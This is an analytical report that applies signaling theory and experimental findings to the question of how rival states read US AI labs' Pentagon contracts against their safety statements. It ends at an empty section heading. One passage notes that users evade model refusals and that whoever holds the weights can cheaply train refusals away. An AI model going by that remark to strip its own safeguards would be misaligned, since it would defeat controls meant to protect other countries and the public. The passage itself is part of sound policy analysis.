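# AI Labs' Defense Contracts and Safety Statements: Which Do Rival States Believe?

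## The companies, their safety statements and the claim to be tested

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI are American companies that build general-purpose AI models, which write text and software, analyze documents and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Companies that build the most capable of these models are called frontier labs. OpenAI, which Sam Altman runs, started the current AI boom when it released ChatGPT in late 2022. Dario Amodei left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Google does most of its frontier work at Google DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis co-founded and now chairs. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023. The company is now called SpaceXAI, but the contracts from this period use the older name.

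Between November 2024 and July 2025, all four companies took on work for the US military or intelligence agencies. By the end of that period, each held an award from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). The sums are small by military standards. *The rise of the military-technology complex*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, covers nine AI firms that hold CDAO awards or own large stakes in firms that do. It reports that the Pentagon had earmarked more than $5.8 billion for them in the last fiscal year, out of a budget of nearly $1 trillion.

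The leaders of these labs had already called publicly, more than once, for international cooperation on AI safety. A common argument is that rival governments, above all China's, treat the defense contracts as the true guide to American intentions and discount the safety statements. This is plausible, but it combines several claims, some of which could be true while others are false.

### What the labs have said about cooperation

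The main statements begin in May 2023. On May 22, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever argued in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for the most advanced AI. The IAEA, or International Atomic Energy Agency, inspects nuclear facilities. Any AI project above a threshold of capability or computing power would answer to an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. They also suggested a joint project under major governments, or an agreed limit on how fast AI capability may grow each year.

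Eight days later, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence calling the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it, as did two co-founders of xAI, Igor Babuschkin and Yuhuai Wu. Other signers include academics from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the research chief of the Russian Association of Artificial Intelligence. The statement doesn't commit its signers to any specific action, but Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said in the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that reducing the risk "will require global action".

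Altman then took the message to China, telling a Beijing conference by video on June 10, 2023, that "the stakes for global cooperation have never been higher", according to Caixin's *OpenAI’s CEO Calls on China to Help Shape AI Safety Guidelines* (2023). The state newspaper Global Times, in *Top scientists call for closer global cooperation in countering AI risks* (2023), reported loud applause and repeated his comparison with the IAEA. So at least one of these statements reached a Chinese audience through state media, and in a friendly tone. The same article cites Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, who doubted that geopolitical tension would leave room for international rules, and it gives the American chip sanctions of October 2022 as background. Chinese doubts about cooperation therefore predate the labs' defense work by well over a year, and finding such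 doubts in 2025 or 2026 is not enough to show that the contracts added to them.

The labs kept making these statements after they had military customers. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* quotes Hassabis as saying in early 2025 that managing the approach to superhuman AI is "going to require everybody to come together". In its statement on the February 2025 Paris AI summit, Anthropic warned of "significant global security dangers" and welcomed the safety commitments that more than 16 AI companies had made.

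In 2026 the calls became more frequent and more specific. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier labs signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. On September 12 Amodei published an essay in favor of such pacing, and Musk, Altman and Hassabis all endorsed it within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Days later Musk proposed that leading American and Chinese firms evaluate one another's models before release (Ruberry, 2026, *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs*). Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, also joined in (Capelouto, 2026, *OpenAI exec is ‘cautiously optimistic’ about the US working with China*).

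On September 23, Altman and Amodei addressed the UN Security Council. According to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), Amodei proposed that governments start with small agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and after that a global alert system. Altman asked for international standards and for fast, secure reporting of safety incidents.

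Anthropic's statements are only partly conciliatory, so they need more careful reading than the rest. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of June 2026, Amodei wants countries to coordinate on biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, but within a coalition of democracies that shares advanced chips among its members, denies them to adversaries and produces AI-powered drones for mutual defense. "Ideally, the entire world would eventually join," he adds. In his September essay, he similarly writes that American firms can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Gordon Goldstein sees an "unprecedented regime of AI arms control" in the company's proposals. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* is less friendly and accuses Amodei of ignoring the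 security dilemma, in which one state's defensive steps look like aggression to another and set off an arms race.

Amodei has published that he wants the United States to stay ahead of China, so an official in Beijing could learn this without seeing Anthropic win a Pentagon contract. AI labs are usually described as talking about cooperation while acting competitively. That description fits OpenAI's 2023 statements fairly well but fits Anthropic's badly.

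### Signals, cheap talk and indices

The September statements drew a challenge at home from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former Trump official, who dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favor the companies already on top. Like any suspicious observer, Sacks was asking whether an insincere company would have made the same statements.

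A signal is something a sender says or does to change what an observer believes about its intentions or abilities. Cheap talk is a statement that is equally easy to make whether or not the sender means it. A costly signal is an act that one type of sender would find too burdensome to imitate, so it helps an observer tell the types apart. For example, a company that truly fears its own technology might give up a year's revenue to make it safer, while one that only wants good publicity would not.

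Researchers at CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, define a costly signal slightly differently in their study of signaling in AI. They count any statement or action for which the sender would suffer a political, reputational or monetary loss if it backed down. By that definition, words can be costly signals too, because a public promise "ties the hands" of the person who makes it if breaking it would harm them.

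In early 2026 Anthropic narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a dangerous model, Axios reported. Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models within days of the September calls for pacing, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). These actions do not prove bad faith, since pacing need not mean stopping releases, but a skeptic would ask what the promises rule out. At the Security Council, Altman pointed to past conduct: "We have unilaterally slowed down in the past." Such a slowdown would be stronger evidence than his speech if a rival could confirm it.

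The political scientist Robert Jervis used the word index for a different sort of evidence: behavior that an observer trusts because it seems tied to the actor's real character or capability, not staged. Barracks and fuel depots, for example, are harder to fake than a general's announcement of how many divisions he has. The defense contracts look more like an index than a signal. The labs presumably signed them to win customers and influence in Washington, not to send Beijing a message, and an observer may trust them for that reason. But a contract pays the company that signs it, so it is not costly in the ordinary sense. A lab that wanted cooperation with China and a lab that did not might both take the money, which would make it hard for an observer to tell them apart. Signaling theory has formal tools for that problem.

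Reassurance means convincing a rival that one does not intend to exploit or attack it. The safety statements are weaker reassurance than people tend to assume, because a person can sincerely want international inspectors for superintelligence and also want his own country to have the stronger army. The contracts contradict the statements only for an observer who took the statements as a promise to stay out of military competition, and the sentence that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed in May 2023 contains no such promise.

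### Why a foreign government would care

Foreign governments have more reason to study the intentions of frontier labs than those of ordinary software companies, partly because of what the labs make. Amodei expects advanced AI to become the dominant source of military and economic power for any nation. If he is even roughly right, the people who decide what to build, how to secure it and whom to sell it to are making strategically important decisions.

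The US government also listens to the labs and their peers. The nine firms that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists examined raised their defense-related lobbying spending from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade. The US Army has sworn four technology executives into a new innovation corps, two of whom have worked at OpenAI. A rival state trying to predict American policy could reasonably want to know what these companies recommend.

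The US government can sometimes overrule a lab's intentions. On June 12, 2026, one day after Amodei published his policy essay, the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026).

Compulsion weakens the other two reasons. The more easily the US government can command a lab, the less the lab's own wishes matter, and the less Beijing can learn from its speeches or contracts that it could not learn by watching Washington. A contract reveals most about a company that was free to refuse it. CSET's researchers add that a firm's motives may diverge from those of its home state, and that officials abroad can misread the mixture. Those officials saw mixed signals in September 2026, when President Trump told the UN General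 Assembly that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI, and Altman and Amodei asked the UN for shared rules the next day.

### The claim as a chain

Spelled out, the argument about contracts and statements has four links, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

1. The rival notices the contracts. Chinese articles, journals and official remarks that name the labs and their military work can settle this, at least in part. A newspaper column does not prove that a decision-maker read it, and silence in public does not prove ignorance, because intelligence services do not publish their reading.

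2. The rival reads the contracts as evidence about the company, the US government or both. What Chinese writers infer is the direct evidence. The contract documents show what a careful reader could learn from them, and signaling theory shows what such a reader ought to conclude, which may be something else again. Two further cases help: Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use, because a lab that refuses some work invites a different reading from one that accepts everything, and Washington's own treatment of Chinese companies with military ties, which is the same inference made in the opposite direction.

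3. The rival gives the contracts more weight than the statements. Experiments and historical studies of how people and governments weigh deeds against words bear on this, though few of their subjects were judging a private company. Chinese texts that discuss a lab's contracts and its safety statements side by side would be better evidence.

4. The rival becomes less willing to cooperate. Here the evidence is what governments did before and after the contracts. It is the hardest to interpret, because chip controls, elections and trade disputes were moving at the same time. Distrust also does not always prevent agreement. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline after the Cuban Missile Crisis, when neither had much reason to trust the other, and the United States and China held their first dialogue on AI under the Trump administration in September 2026, with the labs' defense work well under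 way.

The claim needs all four links to hold, so it is more fragile than it sounds. If each link had, for illustration, an 80 percent chance of holding once the earlier ones held, the whole chain would have a 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent, chance of holding.

No study found so far tests the whole chain directly. Such a test would compare officials of a rival state who had learned of the contracts with officials who had not, and measure how willing each group was to make an agreement. Failing that, it would need a government's internal records explaining why it had turned an agreement down. Researchers rarely get access to such officials or records in Beijing, so the case has to rest on evidence about the separate links.

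## What signaling theory says about a profitable contract

An official in Beijing who learns that OpenAI works for the Pentagon must decide what this reveals about the company. Political scientists have studied this kind of problem since the 1960s, mostly in states. They argue that how much a piece of evidence reveals depends less on whether it is a word or a deed than on whether a different kind of sender would also have produced it.

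Jervis distinguished signals from indices in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). According to *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, a profile in a political science journal, he was combining Thomas Schelling's work on what makes a threat believable with the sociologist Erving Goffman's work on how people manage the impression they make in everyday life. An actor can send a signal "on the cheap", while an index is hard to fake because it is too costly or too much a part of what the actor is.

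One of those reasons can hold without the other. A poker player whose hands shake sacrifices nothing by it, but opponents are still right to watch the hands. People who know they are being watched can change what they show, though. If the labs came to believe that Beijing judged them by their contracts, they could publicize the contracts for paperwork and logistics and keep quiet about the others.

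Jervis also found it odd that governments send signals a bluffer could easily send. He thought President Kennedy's moves in the Berlin crisis of 1961 required little sacrifice and did little to strengthen the American military position. If the other side discounts such gestures, it is hard to see why governments make them. Later theorists looked for the answer in the different ways a signal can be costly.

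### Four ways to pay for credibility

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two types of signal. Leaders can tie their hands by making a public commitment that voters would punish them for breaking, or sink costs by spending money at once, for example on mobilizing troops. In Fearon's mathematical model, leaders never bluff with either type. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon admitted that the logic that rules out bluffing doesn't seem to hold in every real case.

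Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, describes Fearon's distinction between tying hands and sinking costs as the difference between commitment and signaling. Tying hands changes what the sender will want to do later by attaching a penalty to breaking the promise. Sinking costs does not change those later incentives and only reveals what the sender already wanted. Real acts often do both. Branislav Slantchev makes this point about military moves. Mobilizing troops, for example, costs money and also makes it easier to fight.

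The political scientist Kai Quek then noticed that Fearon's two types differ both in when the sender bears the cost and in whether the sender's later conduct changes it. These two properties can combine in four ways. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) added the two missing types and tested all four in experiments. *Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner 2023), the CSET study of signaling in AI, applied the four to AI companies and is the source of the examples in the table.

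| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the cost? | Example for an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | At the start | No | Investing in test facilities and trusted hosting |
| Installment costs | Later, once or repeatedly | No | Committing to monitor incidents in real time |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only for breaking its word | Publishing key facts about a model's training data and dangerous capabilities |
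| Reducible costs | At the start | Yes, the sender recovers some of the cost by keeping its word | Publishing impact assessments and internal audits |

An American nuclear base abroad involves both sunk costs and installments. The US Department of Defense puts the sunk cost of building specialized weapons storage within existing local airbases at $384 million in total. Maintenance is then paid in installments, which Quek estimates at about $260 million a year for one NATO nuclear base. An ally can look at both costs to judge whether the United States will stay.

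Reducible costs are the least intuitive of the four. Building bomb shelters costs a government money now but makes a later war less costly, so its threat to fight becomes more believable. Quek compares this to someone who threatens to move out after a quarrel and has already packed. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Khrushchev received a Soviet military intelligence report that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties, shortly before he wrote to propose a peaceful settlement. Preparing a hospital costs little compared with a war and does nothing to win one, but there is little reason to do it unless war is a real possibility. This helps explain Jervis's puzzle.

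The same reasoning applies to a lab's military work. A company that hires staff with security clearances and adapts its models to run on classified networks has already paid part of the cost of its next military contract. An observer can reasonably expect more such contracts, whatever the company's leaders feel about arms control.

### Claude's delay and GPT-4's system card

The CSET study's main example of a costly signal from a lab is Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released a similarly capable product. Anthropic wanted to avoid setting off a rush in which competitors cut corners on safety. The study classes the potential revenue it gave up in the meantime as an installment cost, because the losses built up over time and Anthropic could not expect to recover them.

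OpenAI is the contrasting case. In March 2023, it released GPT-4 with a "system card", a long document about the model's risks that was meant to show that OpenAI took safety seriously. Researchers received it well. But ChatGPT had come out four months earlier, and competitors were already hurrying to catch up. Google created a "green lane" to get products through its internal reviews faster. OpenAI had meant ChatGPT as a low-key research preview, not as a message to anyone, but its release overshadowed the system card.

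This is the closest precedent in the signaling literature, though only a partial one, for the idea that contracts drown out safety statements. The study's judgment rests on a reading of events, not a measurement of what observers believed, and the main audience was the American AI industry, which could watch the commercial race from the inside. Anthropic's delay has a different weakness as a signal. Outsiders could not easily tell whether the company was holding back a finished product or did not have one ready, so they had little reason to see the delay as a sacrifice.

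Helen Toner, who co-wrote the study, was on OpenAI's board when it was published. A month later, she and three other directors fired Altman. She has since said that the study's favorable treatment of Anthropic enraged him and that he lied to other directors to get her removed (Fortune, 2024). Readers may wonder whether the boardroom conflict biased the comparison, but it is awkward for a director to praise a competitor, and people don't usually do it for advantage.

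Both governments and companies send signals. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* calls the coupling of public and private messages "a powerful source of costly signaling". When a government and its companies say compatible things and act accordingly, each makes the other more believable. When they clash, as they did at the UN in September 2026, it makes sense to give more weight to whichever can carry out an agreement, usually the government. A government's signals can also backfire. CSET's researchers cite the US promotion of "democratic AI", which exposes Washington to charges of hypocrisy when its partners violate democratic AI's principles.

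### What a military contract costs a lab

*Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) states that a credible signal must be costly to a dishonest sender, though not necessarily to an honest one. A defense contract fails this strict test because the money goes to the lab. A lab that cares nothing for cooperation with China does not suffer by taking the Pentagon's money.

The contracts do have some downsides, however, including trouble with staff. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reports that Google's 2026 deal with the Pentagon blindsided and enraged some of its employees. An angry workforce can harm a company in an industry where success can depend on a few hundred researchers. But anger among some employees does not amount to many resignations, and Google went ahead anyway.

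A lab may also lose reputation, especially if it breaks an earlier promise in order to take the work. The reaction when Anthropic weakened its safety policy in early 2026 gives some idea of this, although that change did not concern a military contract. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, says the company is dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself. Such criticism gives a public promise its force, because a company that could reverse itself without complaint would not be bound by what it had promised. The criticism does not show whether Anthropic lost any customers.

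Lost foreign sales could be the largest cost. A ministry in a neutral country might not want to buy software from a supplier to the US military. No public figures seem to show a frontier lab losing foreign business for this reason, so this cost is a conjecture for now.

All of these losses are larger for some labs than for others. A company that has publicly promised restraint, and whose employees joined because they worry about dangerous AI, has more to lose from a military contract than a company with neither. The committed lab should therefore be somewhat less likely to sign, so a signature is weak evidence against commitment. This is roughly what the common argument says, but the mechanism is the reverse of an ordinary costly signal, in which the sender accepts a loss to prove something good about itself. Here, the least committed labs lose the least by signing.

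A lab that accepts these costs does prove its loyalty to the US government. That may reassure Washington, but Beijing has less reason to be reassured.

Refusing a contract is much closer to a textbook costly signal. The company gives up revenue and access, and it may suffer further losses. In 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" (Drew, 2026, *Anthropic Has a Strong Legal Case Against Trump’s DoD*). An insincere company would accept such losses only if it greatly valued its reputation in Beijing.

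A contract works better as an index, but how well depends on what the observer wants to learn. It is strong evidence that the US military wants frontier AI and can buy it, and it leaves no doubt that the company will do at least some military work. It is much weaker evidence of whether the company would give up a safety limit under pressure or support a treaty.

### Why reassurance is harder than making threats

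Most of the classic work on signals concerns threats. In coercive bargaining, two states quarrel over something, such as territory, and each wants to look more determined than it may be. In reassurance, a state wants to look less dangerous. The same contract can therefore help a state coerce but hurt its efforts to reassure. An American official who wants to deter an attack on Taiwan may be pleased that Beijing has noticed the labs' military work, while one who wants a treaty on AI safety may wish it had not.

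Yoder argues that reassuring a rival is systematically harder than making a credible threat, though not impossible. Part of the reason is that a leader who truly intends to fight loses nothing by vowing to fight, because he won't have to face the consequences of backing down. A peaceful state usually has to give something up to prove it is peaceful. It can disarm, for example, but that leaves it exposed to third countries and to the rival it was trying to calm. Many peaceful states decide that this is too much to give up, so they behave like hostile states that are hiding their intentions.

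Frontier labs are in a similar position. A lab that sincerely wants international limits on AI might refuse all military work, but it would lose money and influence in Washington, and less careful competitors might take its place. So its leaders could decide in good faith to sign a defense contract.

Shifts in power also make intentions harder to judge. A state that is growing stronger has good reason to be friendly now and show its real aims later. Yoder's example is China in the early 2000s, when American observers could not tell whether it was cooperating from conviction or waiting until it was stronger. If AI makes the United States much more powerful, the positions are reversed. Beijing then has to guess how American leaders will act when they have less to fear, and it can learn little about that from a friendly speech or a modest contract in 2025.

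A lab's motives are also hard to infer. It may take military work for the money, out of patriotism, to protect computer networks, or to keep some say over how the military uses AI, and these motives have different implications for China. Yoder points out that a state with hostile aims will try to present an unfriendly act as having little to do with its rival. The rival therefore has little reason to believe an innocent explanation, even when it is true.

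Public promises also have less force when made to an adversary. Voters who distrust China are unlikely to punish an American president for breaking his word to Beijing. Labs have a different and possibly better audience in their employees. If a company promised to slow its automated research and then broke that promise, the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* could punish it by leaving. That threat might constrain a lab on safety research more than voters constrain a president on arms control, but it does not constrain the military.

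Trager shows in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* that a statement can still carry information when making it does the speaker no direct harm. A state that makes a threat risks a breach with the other side that may spread to the rest of their relationship, and a state that cares little about the issue will not want to take that risk. Something similar might apply to the labs' safety statements, although Trager was writing about threats between states. When Altman and Amodei asked the UN for shared rules the day after Trump had rejected global regulation, they risked annoying a government that is both their customer and their regulator. Beijing could reasonably give that appeal more weight than one that pleased everybody in Washington.

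### Making American restraint credible

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply this theory to advanced AI. They start from the possibility that other governments might come to fear that very powerful AI could give the United States a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that it could get its way on everything that matters and keep that position indefinitely. Patell and Guest are not sure that this is technically possible, but a government that expected it might attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war. They use "restraint" to mean a policy of not threatening other countries' survival even if the United States gains the ability to do so.

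The four mechanisms look quite different in this setting. Suppose the United States offers to pay a sunk cost *c* to show that it is restrained. Let *R* be the benefit of avoiding a preventive attack to a restrained United States, and *A* the benefit to an aggressive one. The payment separates the two only if the restrained type would make it and the aggressive type would not:

*R* > *c* > *A*

But the aggressive type gains more from avoiding the attack, because it survives and then dominates everyone else. Its gain, *A*, is therefore larger than the restrained type's gain, *R*, and no value of *c* can separate the two, since an aggressive government would bear any cost that a restrained one would. Installment costs fail for the same reason, because the sender incurs them regardless of what it does later.

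Tying hands works differently because the penalty, *k*, falls only on a government that breaks its promise. The penalty deters an aggressive government if *k* exceeds *G*, the gain from exploiting the advantage. Patell and Guest doubt that ordinary reputational penalties could be that large. American voters might not object to a broken promise that benefited them, and other countries can't do much to punish a state that no longer needs them.

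They think reducible costs are more promising. The United States could place assets in escrow and get them back only if it kept its commitment. The amount at stake would still have to exceed *G*, but the arrangement would not depend on anyone being angry about a broken commitment. They acknowledge that governments have almost no experience with this.

Another problem remains even if the numbers work out, because presidents, generals and company executives leave office, and those who stay may change as they become more powerful. Patell and Guest call this the type-shift problem. Evidence about what Altman or Amodei wants today is a poor guide to what their successors will want, and the same is true of the officials who buy their models.

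Patell and Guest's most ambitious idea is to remove the option of aggression altogether, by building AI systems that lack certain dangerous capabilities or that refuse to use them even when the operator asks. Labs could help directly because they write the "model specs" that describe how an AI system should behave, and these could include a rule about respecting other countries' sovereignty. A lab that sold the military models with such limits built in would be offering Beijing more than a verbal assurance.

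It would be hard to prove, though. Users often find ways around a model's refusals, and anyone who holds the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, can cheaply train the refusals away. Beijing would also need to know that the Pentagon did not secretly have another model. *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, by the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, points out that outsiders need to be confident that a developer's account of how people use its technology is complete and accurate, but the information that would convince them may compromise security or trade secrets. In classified work, the customer wants this information kept secret. Brundage takes some hope from arms control, where the United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested methods of detecting nuclear explosions.

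Patell and Guest are more optimistic about less extreme situations, where a rival doubts that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, or that the United States would abuse it. Partial reassurance may then be enough to stop the rival from attacking. They consider diplomatic statements to be useful evidence, though noisy. By the same logic, a contract that only slightly raises suspicion could matter if a government was already close to a decision.

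They also explain why a rival might see no difference between a lab and its government. They cite the 2025 Pentagon awards of up to $200 million as a sign that the government wants to buy these capabilities, and they quote earlier research which found that Chinese military writers treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's system for playing the board game Go, as an extension of American state power. AlphaGo became famous years before the contracts. If Chinese analysts already thought of DeepMind this way, they had less to learn from the 2025 awards.

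### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief in light of evidence, helps show how much a contract should matter. The probabilities in this example are invented, and readers can substitute their own.

A lab is "committed" here if it would keep to its safety limits even against its own interest. The observer starts 30 percent confident that a lab is committed, which means odds of 0.30 to 0.70, or about 0.43. For each piece of evidence, the observer multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing that evidence from a committed lab divided by the probability of seeing it from an uncommitted one.

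The lab publishes a safety statement. A committed lab would do this with probability 0.9 and an uncommitted one with probability 0.8, since a statement is easy to make. The ratio is 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, which raises belief that the lab is committed from 30 percent to 32.5 percent. The lab then signs a military contract, which a committed lab would do with probability 0.7 and an uncommitted one with probability 0.95, a ratio of about 0.74. Multiplying the starting odds of 0.43 by both ratios gives 0.43 × 1.125 × 0.74, or about 0.36, so belief ends near 26 percent.

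So the contract is stronger evidence than the statement, and it would take nearly three independent statements of this kind to cancel it out. But people who give more weight to actions than to words can still overestimate the contract's effect. The observer's estimate has fallen only from 30 percent to 26, because most labs of either type would have signed.

If every lab without a contract had refused one, the probability of refusing would be 0.3 for a committed lab and 0.05 for an uncommitted one, and a refusal would raise belief that a lab is committed from 30 percent to 72 percent. But some uncommitted labs have no contract because nobody offered them one. If the probability that an uncommitted lab would openly refuse is only 0.02, and the figure for committed labs stays at 0.3, the ratio is 15 and belief rises to about 87 percent. The result is sensitive to the probability for uncommitted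 labs, which is also the hardest number to estimate because hardly any lab has refused.

However, China would be signing an agreement with the US government, not with a lab, so the example must also link the lab's character to the government's behavior. Suppose the government would keep an AI agreement with probability 0.32 if the lab is committed and 0.29 if it is not. If *p* is the observer's belief that the lab is committed, the probability that the government keeps the agreement is 0.29 + 0.03*p*.

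| What the observer learns | Belief that the lab is committed | Belief that the government would keep an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 30% | 29.9% |
| Safety statement only | 32.5% | 30.0% |
| Contract only | 24% | 29.7% |
| Statement and contract | 26% | 29.8% |
| Open refusal only | 87% | 31.6% |

The belief about the government hardly moves in any row. Even a refusal that transforms the lab's reputation adds less than two percentage points.

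The example treats the statement and the contract as independent once the lab's type is known. But a company may issue a safety statement because it has just taken military money and wants to look better, which would make the statement even weaker evidence. The example also ignores what a contract reveals about the government. When the Pentagon buys frontier models from four companies, it shows how much it wants military AI, and Beijing can learn this without forming any view of Altman or Amodei.

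The terms of a contract also matter, and they have changed. On June 5, 2026, a national security directive ordered US agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). A committed lab should be less willing to sign on those terms. If its probability of signing fell from 0.7 to 0.4, a contract alone would lower an observer's belief that the lab is committed from 30 percent to about 15 percent, rather than to 24 percent. Contracts signed after the directive may therefore be stronger evidence about a company's commitment than those signed in 2024 and 2025.

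The same directive makes the lab's character less useful for predicting what the government will do, because an agency can replace a supplier that objects. The small gap between 0.32 and 0.29 reflects this. If the military depended on one irreplaceable lab, the two numbers might be 0.6 and 0.2, and an open refusal would raise belief in the government's word from 32 percent to about 55 percent. The smaller gap is more plausible because four labs held Pentagon awards in 2025.

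## Experiments and historical studies of how observers weigh deeds and words

Signaling theory describes what a careful observer should conclude from a contract or a speech, but real people may reason differently. Political scientists have looked for the differences in surveys, in games that students play for money, and in officials' papers in government archives. Their results only partly support the idea that deeds outweigh words. Acts that require a large sacrifice usually persuade people more than acts that require none, but a small sacrifice often adds nothing. The effect also depends heavily on whether the act looks friendly or hostile and on what the observer already believed.

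### Free, cheap and expensive threats

In December 2017, Quek recruited 1,707 American adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They all read that Country X threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each person learned about only one of the four kinds of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". They then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The table gives the average ratings.

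| Type of cost | Free threat | Low-cost threat | High-cost threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Installment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

High-cost threats were more believable than free ones, except when the cost was paid in installments, where the difference was small enough to be chance. Low-cost threats were more believable than free ones only when X could get its money back by carrying out the threat. With the other three kinds of cost, they scored slightly below free ones, though chance could explain that too. Fearon had suggested that small costs might not help because a half-hearted gesture shows that the sender was unwilling to make a bigger one.

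If the same holds for reassurance, which Quek did not test, modest gestures by AI labs may do little to reassure rival states. A company that spends a small part of its budget on outside safety testing might be no more convincing abroad than one that only talks about safety.

Free threats were also more effective than the term "cheap talk" suggests. In the sunk-cost experiment, 54 percent of the people who read about a free threat found it credible. In Quek's earlier games, which were played for money, free threats deterred 51 percent of the players who received them online and 56 percent of those in a laboratory at MIT. Senders with a stronger reason to fight were more likely to pay for a signal, roughly as theory predicts, but receivers were just as likely to back down whether or not the sender had paid. Rival states might likewise be no more likely to believe a lab that gives up revenue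 to prove its sincerity.

These ratings need some caution. A free threat is the same in all four experiments, since X pays nothing whatever it does, yet its average rating ranges from 3.11 to 4.45 depending on how the question describes the cost. In three of the four experiments, that 1.34-point gap is larger than what X gained by paying the highest cost. Reducible costs look so effective largely because their free version scored so low. At the highest cost, they scored about the same as tied hands.

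Quek left the countries unnamed to keep people's existing opinions out of the results. An official in Beijing judging OpenAI knows the company is American, so existing opinions may affect that judgment.

### Why peaceful players fail to reassure each other

Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested reassurance directly in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*. Their 321 participants, nearly all Purdue University undergraduates, repeatedly played a two-stage game with changing partners, producing 8,046 observations. The game follows a mathematical model by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, who concluded that two peaceful states can always find a way to reassure each other, however suspicious they are at the start.

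A computer made each player either "benign" or "hostile". Players did not know their partner's type, only the chance that the partner was benign, which was one third, one half or two thirds. In the second stage, a benign player earned the most, $1, if both cooperated. A hostile player earned $1 by betraying a partner who cooperated. Anyone who cooperated and was betrayed got nothing, and two players who both refused to cooperate got 33 cents each. The first stage offered the same choices, with payoffs from a fifth of these amounts to double.

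Kydd's solution depends on setting the right stakes in the first stage. If they are tiny, a hostile player will cooperate in order to exploit the partner later, and if they are very high, benign players are too afraid to cooperate. The students' choices fit this pattern. Benign players made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 percent at the highest. With equal numbers of benign and hostile players, the likelihood ratio of a cooperative move would have risen from less than 1.5 to more than 5.

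But reassurance failed far more often than the model predicts. Even at the best stakes, both players in a benign pair cooperated in the second stage only a little over 40 percent of the time. The most favorable combination of stakes and starting trust raised this to 54 percent. When players knew their partner had only a one-in-three chance of being benign, 60 to 80 percent of benign pairs failed to cooperate even at middling stakes. Kydd had expected that low initial trust would not be an obstacle if the players chose the right stakes.

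Much of this caution cost players money. In one high-trust version of the game, a benign player could expect 91 cents from cooperating at first and 65 cents from refusing. Across all the situations in which cooperating was the better choice, benign players refused 43.4 percent of the time. Those who refused also learned less when their partner cooperated. Their confidence that the partner was benign rose by 19 percentage points, compared with 25 among players who had cooperated, and they guessed the partner's type correctly 65 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for those who had cooperated.

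So pessimistic players discounted friendly acts, which made their judgments worse. But Yoder and Haynes did not assign anyone to be pessimistic, so the comparison can't show that pessimism caused the refusals.

A defense contract resembles a refusal to cooperate more than a friendly move. Refusals in this game were weaker evidence of hostility than they might seem, because many benign players refused for fear of being exploited. A lab may likewise take Pentagon money because it fears what China will build, and an observer who reads every contract as proof of hostile intent would often be wrong.

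The players could not talk to each other, so the game does not compare deeds with words. Using students is less of a problem than it seems. Yoder and Haynes argue that economics students at a well-regarded university are likely to understand the incentives, though they concede that experienced policymakers might behave more as Kydd predicts. Quek cites research in which an elite sample responded to costly signals much as a national sample did.

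### Friendly acts, hostile acts and prior beliefs

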